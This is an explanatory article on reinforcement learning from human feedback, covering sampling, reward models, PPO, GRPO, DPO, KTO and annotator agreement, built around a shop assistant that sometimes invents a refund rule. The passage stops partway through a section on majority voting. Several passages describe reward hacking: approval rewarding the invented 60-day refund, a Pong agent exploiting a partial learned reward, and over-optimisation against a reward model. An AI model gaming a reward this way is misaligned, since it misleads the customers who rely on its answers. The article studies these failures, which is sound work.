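# Human feedback as a training signal for AI systems whose outputs vary

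## What makes an AI system non-deterministic, and what is human feedback on it?

A language model is a program that continues text. It may answer the same question differently each time, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, which means people's judgements of the outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how good a single answer is, or whether a customer liked it. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever brings higher numbers. The difficulty is that a person judges only one or a few of the many outputs the model could have produced.

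Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI extended the method to language models in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface, and people preferred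 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Those models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list training on preferences as the last of three standard stages in making a language model.

### One input, many outputs

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function named softmax:

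$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one of the four at random in those proportions, appends it to the text, computes fresh probabilities for the next position, and carries on until it draws a token that marks the end.

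Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all the outputs it could produce for one input. A sample is one output drawn from that distribution. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early draw can determine much of what follows. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to justify that answer.

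A program could instead always take the likeliest token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. In principle that removes the variation, but the text comes out generic and repetitive. Sampling straight from the probabilities has the opposite fault. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that together they turn up often enough to produce strange sentences. The common compromise is temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides every score before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens and values above 1 spread it out, as the textbook's toy vocabulary shows:

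| Token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

People who build products on commercial models often can no longer set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request with a non-default temperature, and on earlier models a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1.

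### An opened item

Take a shop with an automated support assistant. A customer asks whether an opened item can go back. The shop's written terms allow it within 14 days, for store credit. In 90% of samples the assistant gives those terms correctly. In the other 10% it invents a rule, for instance that opened items qualify for a full refund within 60 days, and it does so in the same fluent and courteous style. (The natural word for the shop's rules would be "policy", but in reinforcement learning the policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. Hence "terms".)

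The two percentages are totals over a very large number of different wordings. A developer who asks the question ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no wrong answers. If a thousand customers ask it in a day, roughly a hundred will be told about a rule that does not exist.

Lowering the temperature makes a model produce the likelier continuation more often, whether it is true or false. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the continuation that leads to the real terms has probability 0.9 and the one that leads to the invented rule has 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the invented rule to about 1.2% of samples, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 25%. But on a question where the invented rule had a 60% share, a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 69%. Making the model give the right terms more often on both questions requires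 information about which answer is better, and human feedback is one source of it.

### The forms feedback takes

People can respond to the assistant's answer in several ways:

- Preference comparison: an annotator sees two samples for the same question and picks the one that states 14 days over the one that promises 60.
- Rating: an annotator gives a single answer 6 out of 7.
- Thumbs-up or thumbs-down: the customer clicks a symbol under the answer.
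- Edit: a member of staff strikes out "full refund within 60 days" and writes in the real terms before the message goes out.
- Written comment: a reviewer notes that the tone is fine but the shop has no 60-day rule.
- Behaviour: the customer presses the button that regenerates the answer, or gives up and telephones the shop.

Developers have relied most on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and that on simulated robots, a model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores. One ranking can provide many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, common practice is still to train on rankings and keep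 ratings as extra information.

Forms of feedback differ in how much they show about the reason for a judgement. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7, along with separate yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the output contained a hallucination (made-up information) and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. With that form, an annotator can give the 60-day answer high marks for manner and still record that the rule is made up. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines both judgements in one click. A request to regenerate an answer is even harder to interpret, since the customer may have found the first one wrong or too long, or may have just been curious. Systems have nevertheless learned from behaviour for a long time. Stiennon and colleagues point to earlier work that ranked search results using people's clicks, and Lambert describes image generators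 such as Midjourney, which show several pictures for each request and whose makers train on the user's pick.

A written comment can convey the most, provided the model can act on it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model receives its first output and a person's comment on it, then writes several refinements. A scoring function picks the refinement that best incorporates the comment, and the researchers train the model on the chosen refinements. They also tested whether models could use such comments to remove offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, a 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.7%, and the two smallest versions about 1%.

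### Feedback, reward, ground truth and evaluation

Suppose a customer receives the invented answer, politely phrased, is pleased to learn of a full refund, and clicks thumbs-up. That click is feedback, one person's reaction to one sample. Training software turns the click into a number, perhaps +1, called the reward. It does this either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. The ground truth is a standard of correctness that does not depend on whether anyone liked the answer. Here it is the shop's written terms, and by that standard the answer is wrong. An evaluation measures the system, for example by drawing 500 answers to questions about returns, checking each against the terms and reporting the share that are correct.

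| Sampled answer | Feedback | Reward | Against the shop's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, store credit only | Thumbs-down from a customer who wanted the money back | −1 | Correct |
| Full refund within 60 days | Thumbs-up | +1 | Wrong |

Not every customer will react like these two, but the same problem arises if customers only tend to react that way. If 60% of customers who hear the real terms click thumbs-up, and 90% of those who hear the invented refund do, then 63% of all answers get a thumbs-up at the original 90/10 split. If the model invented the refund half the time, 75% would get one. Approval would rise by 12 percentage points while accuracy fell from 90% to 50%.

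Feedback can also differ from what the developers want even when nobody has made a mistake. In its 2019 work on summaries, OpenAI asked annotators only to make sure the summaries were accurate. The annotators preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source text, which are about as accurate as a summary can be, and the models learned to copy.

Turning feedback into a reward loses some information. Lambert mentions an eight-point scale of preference between two answers that the developers reduced to a better-or-worse signal for training. Christiano and colleagues split a tie evenly between the two clips and dropped any pair that the person could not compare. The zero point of the reward scale also means little. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero, so a positive reward meant that an answer scored above a typical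 human-written one and had no fixed relation to whether it was true. The comparisons themselves are relative, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If one answer invents a 60-day refund rule and the other a lifetime refund, an annotator will sensibly pick the first, and the data will record an invented rule as the preferred answer.

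Feedback, reward and ground truth are easy to tell apart in games, because a game has its own score. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the feedback was contractors' choices between clips, the reward came from a neural network fitted to those choices, and the ground truth for evaluation was the game's score, which the learning program never saw. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless identical rallies. The researchers could see this failure in the game's score. It happened because the player was maximising a learned reward that captured only part of the real one.

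The same experiments suggest that feedback is more than a noisy copy of the truth. In the driving game Enduro, a program rarely overtakes another car through random exploration, so it learns little from the score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the program trained on their feedback outperformed one that the same team had trained on the score. Some goals have no score at all. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and they could judge the result only by watching it.

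Much evaluation of language models also relies on people's opinions. Stiennon and colleagues define their "ground-truth task" as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Ouyang and colleagues' main measure was again annotators' preference, on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. During training, annotators put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on preferences can improve accuracy as well as approval. It helped that annotators could check those answers against the source text, whereas the customer with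 the opened item has only the assistant's word for the 60-day refund.

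## How does a human judgement become a change in the model?

When an annotator picks the 14-day answer over the 60-day one, the choice produces a single bit of data. That bit doesn't indicate which of the assistant's billions of parameters to adjust, or by how much. In the standard method, developers sample outputs, collect comparisons, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then shift the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Several newer methods skip one of these stages.

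### InstructGPT's three steps

InstructGPT is still the usual textbook case, partly because OpenAI published the size of every dataset. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first helped to produce example answers for about 13,000 prompts (the inputs a model receives). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it was the reference model. The penalty described below keeps the policy close to this reference model.

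In the second step, contractors ranked several sampled outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

The third step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy. Developers use a reward model mainly because training could otherwise go only as fast as people could read the policy's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of semi-supervised learning, because the labelled examples train the reward model and the policy then improves on unlabelled ones. It adds that developers can also test the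 reward model by itself.

Comparisons can also teach a model things that are hard to demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A model that only imitates its annotators will struggle to write better than they do. But annotators don't have to be good at the task themselves to judge answers, because they can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.

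Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. A separate group of contractors, who had labelled none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model got worse at some public language benchmarks, but mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on removed much of that loss without lowering the preference scores.

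### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one from a language model, whose last layer turns an internal summary of the text (12,288 numbers in the largest GPT-3) into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They replace this layer with one that has a single output.

No annotator ever supplied such a number, so the developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

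$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The middle expression is the softmax again, over two rewards. If the 14-day answer scores 1 point more than the 60-day answer, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

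Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the annotator's choice 1 point higher than the alternative. The loss is 0.31, and training pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27, which is one minus the predicted probability of that choice. If the model instead scores the choice 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73, so comparisons that the model gets wrong have a larger effect. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches how often annotators make that choice. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the 14-day answer, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99.

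Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing in these formulas. The fitted gap also doesn't show the reason for a split vote. A gap of 1 fits equally well whether a hundred annotators all lean weakly towards one answer or 73 are certain it is better and 27 are certain it is worse.

A ranking of nine outputs contains six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, so Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt to keep prompts with long rankings from dominating.

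### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim would be the highest average reward. But the reward model has only seen certain kinds of answers, and its scores are unreliable on unfamiliar ones, which a policy under pressure to score highly may well find (over-optimisation, the subject of a later section). The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

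Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is an average over the policy's own samples. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' output distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

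This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's samples, so they combine into one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z(x)$, so that the results sum to 1:

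$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta = \log\pi^* + \log Z$. Substituting this into the minimisation leaves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

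The shop's assistant shows how much depends on $\beta$. The reference model gives the real terms 90% of the time and the invented rule 10%. For simplicity, let every answer of one kind have the same reward, with a gap of 1 between the two kinds:

| β | Share of invented answers if the real terms score 1 higher | Share of invented answers if the invented rule scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 23% |
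| 0.5 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.96% |

A small $\beta$ makes the policy follow the reward model closely, even when the reward model is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, though these values are hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. A later section covers how the reweighting affects the unwanted outputs that remain.

### Learning from samples

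The formula for $\pi^*$ is exact, but nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens each. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial instead. The policy produces samples, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the good ones more likely. The rule for doing so is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

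$J$ is the average reward and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled output $y$ more probable. The bracket in front of it, called the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, which is typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. Each update makes the sampled output more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, with a push proportional to the difference.

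Suppose the assistant's correct answers earn 1 and its invented ones earn 0, with a baseline of 0.9. A correct sample then has an advantage of 0.1 and an invented one has −0.9. Ten typical samples will give nine slight pushes towards the real terms and one strong push away from the invented rule. Without a baseline, each correct sample would push with a weight of 1 and the invented one would have no effect. The average update is the same either way, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so the $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ terms average to zero over the policy's samples. The baseline only reduces noise, but this reduction is very important when training on a limited number of samples.

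Developers usually include the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each sample's reward. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token.

Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which adds a value function and a clipping rule to the basic rule. The value function is another network, which learns to predict the reward and supplies the baseline. The clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, a sample stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that token is 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy sampled it. PPO works, but it takes a lot of computation, because the developers have to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model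 and the value function together, and the policy has to keep generating text throughout training.

### Comparing samples with each other

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without the value function. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group is the baseline. In the version that Lambert gives, the advantage of sample $i$ is

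$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers to the question about the opened item receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group gives no signal, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong.

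GRPO therefore relies on the model giving different answers to the same prompt. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will give four correct answers in a row about 66% of the time, so about two thirds of its groups of four would contribute nothing to training. Groups of 16 would reduce that to about 19%, but the model would have to generate four times as much text per prompt.

According to Lambert, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 0.94 without the division. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for this reason, but a rare success on a hard problem may deserve the extra weight. When the scores come from a reward model, the division can also amplify noise. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same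 advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a difference that may be pure noise gets as much weight as the difference between right and wrong.

### Skipping the reward model: DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. If a reward function determines an optimal policy, then the optimal policy reveals the reward function, up to a constant. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

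$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

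Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for answer $y$ to the reference model's. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The developers supply pairs of answers, and the training program compares how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. These log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, act as an implicit reward.

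At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the 14-day answer and halves that of the 60-day answer, the predicted preference rises only to 53% with $\beta$ at 0.1. To reach 73%, the odds between the two answers have to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. These are probabilities of exact wordings, so the shift is spread over many tokens. For two 100-token answers, it is about 5% per token.

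Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the implicit reward ranks them in the wrong order. When the researchers tried a version without this weight, the model could degenerate.

The researchers' cleanest test of DPO against PPO used film reviews. A model completed each of 25,000 review openings four times, and a ready-made sentiment classifier compared the completions in place of a human judge, giving six comparisons per opening. Because the true reward was known, the researchers could measure how much of it each method obtained at a given distance from the reference model, and DPO obtained more than PPO. DPO also matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the two methods compare at the size of current systems.

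In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data to determine the rewards. In practice, DPO learns from whichever answers are in the dataset, and these may come from a different model, as happens when developers reuse public preference data. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model to imitate the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch. Even then, a fixed set of pairs cannot correct a new fault that the policy picks up during training, because no pair contains that fault.

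### Learning from a single label: KTO

The shop's customers see only one answer, rather than two side by side, and may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that can learn from such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually give losses more weight.

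KTO starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the compact notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies KTO to a different kind of text generator, the value of an example is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

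and the loss is $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$. A desirable answer gains value as the policy makes it more likely than the reference model did, and an undesirable one gains value as it becomes less likely. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ allow developers to count the two kinds differently, for instance when complaints greatly outnumber compliments. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It stands in for the missing second answer, because the method judges each output against what the policy produces on average.

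The curve $\sigma$ is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, so the push fades as an answer's log-ratio moves far from the reference point $z_0$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an undesirable answer whose log-ratio is 20 below $z_0$ gets about 42% of the maximum push. An undesirable answer 20 above $z_0$ gets the same, even though the policy has moved strongly in the wrong direction. The weaker push protects the model from mistaken labels that contradict everything else it has learned, but it can also make KTO slow to correct an error that the policy has become much more likely to produce.

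Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, discarding the record of which answers were paired, and KTO still matched or exceeded DPO. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. The idea came from a cruder experiment, in which the researchers ran a simplified PPO on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. This did as well as DPO on all but the largest of seven models.

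These comparisons are more informative for larger models. In the tests that led up to KTO, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the target answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Preference training of any kind added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a tie between two methods at those sizes is not very informative. The better methods matched the target answers only at 13 billion parameters and above. For these larger models, the KTO paper concludes that no single loss is best everywhere.

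### Keeping the best of several: rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, the simplest method in Lambert's textbook, needs no new loss function. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or some other check scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. The experiment with written comments in the previous section used a variant of this method, in which a scoring function chose among several refinements.

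If the assistant writes four answers and the scorer reliably recognises the shop's real terms, the chosen answer will be correct unless all four are wrong, which happens once in 10,000 prompts. If the scorer instead gives higher scores to generous answers, it will choose an invented refund whenever one appears among the four, which happens for 34% of prompts. Invented answers would then be over three times as common in the new training set as they were in the assistant's original answers.

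Rejection sampling trains the model only on the highest-scoring answers, so it discards much of the information in the scores. The other answers become less likely only because the probabilities have to sum to 1. But the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is stable and easy to run, and developers can inspect the chosen answers before training on them.

### What each method needs

| Method | Feedback it needs | Does it learn from fresh samples? |
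|---|---|---|
| PPO | A score for each sample, usually from a reward model fitted to comparisons | Yes, throughout training |
| GRPO | Scores for several answers to the same prompt | Yes, a group for each prompt |
| DPO | Pairs in which one answer is preferred | Not in its basic form, which uses a fixed dataset |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Not in its basic form, which uses a fixed dataset |
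| Rejection sampling | Scores that pick the best of several answers | Partly: the model writes new answers at the start of each round |

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which train on outputs sampled from the current version of the policy, although each batch becomes slightly out of date while the algorithm is using it. They can respond to mistakes that appear only during training, but they need outputs scored faster than a person can manage in practice. DPO and KTO can use human labels directly, and developers can make them partly on-policy by pausing training occasionally to sample and label new answers.

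### Where people still come in

Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT, and human annotators now write a smaller share of the data. Lambert traces this change through several published recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, began with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, many of them written by other models. It then used DPO on preference pairs judged by a language model, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, relied much more on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DeepSeek ran this at large scale, used rejection sampling to build a new fine-tuning set from the results, and finished with a round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Recipes from 2026 add multi-teacher distillation, in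 which several models train a single student.

One of the two substitutes for the human label in these recipes is a judge model, a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. People still influence its verdicts by writing instructions. In the early work on AI feedback that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people contributed a written rubric for the model to apply. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers according to a list of written principles. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook describes AI-generated data as "increasingly replacing human annotation" and covers the use of rubrics as rewards.

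The other substitute is an automatic check. For the question about the opened item, a short program could search the answer for "14 days" and "store credit" and return 1 or 0. GRPO could use that number directly, without an annotator or a reward model. Someone still has to write the check and decide what counts as passing. The program would also return 1 for an answer that stated the terms correctly but insulted the customer.

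Human comparisons remain most useful for qualities that no program can check. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Lambert also says that nobody can write down a loss function that captures what people want from a model's outputs, so preference data serves as a proxy that is hard to replace. A judge model can imitate such preferences cheaply, but developers can check whether it does so faithfully only by comparing its judgements with those of people.

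In 2026, the shop could sensibly have a program check the number of days and the form of the refund, and have a judge model apply a rubric on whether the answer addresses the customer's question. The annotators could then spend their time comparing pairs of accurate answers and choosing the one a disappointed customer would rather receive.

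## How accurate are the human judgements?

All the training methods in the previous section treat people's choices as evidence of which answer is better, but that evidence is sometimes poor. An annotator may misread an answer, or judge it differently on another day. Two annotators may want different things. Most annotators may believe the same confidently stated falsehood, such as the 60-day refund. Collecting more labels helps a great deal with misreadings and changes of mind, but it doesn't settle conflicts between people or correct mistakes that most people make.

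### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who supplied none of the data agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. Both annotator figures are now mainly historical reference points.

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in very different ways. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so annotators who are right 84% of the time agree with each other about 73% of the time. The rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and the other 55% were toss-ups between equally good answers, in which case nobody would be making mistakes. High agreement doesn't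 prove accuracy either, since ten annotators who all mistakenly believe in the 60-day refund will agree perfectly.

More recent datasets usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two choices are equally common, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa for its HelpSteer datasets. This version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so its values are not directly comparable with that 0.45. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for more than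 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators.

That last figure partly reflects how the researchers cleaned the data. For each comparison, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. This filtering raises agreement even when annotators guess at random. Among five coin tosses, for example, at least three always match, so keeping three matching tosses would produce perfect agreement by chance. The effect is weaker for NVIDIA's annotators because they used a six-step scale. Wang and colleagues list the filtering as one reason for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

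People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 had written to questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, even though the questions were their own and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons that gap could easily be chance. Some of the disagreement between annotators in other studies may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency.

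Annotators may have no preference about some content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined public datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar content more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call such answers "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for responses people give because they were asked, despite having no opinion.

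### What averaging can do

If errors are independent and each annotator is right more often than wrong, a majority vote is more accurate than a single vote:

| Chance that one annotator picks the better answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 93% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |

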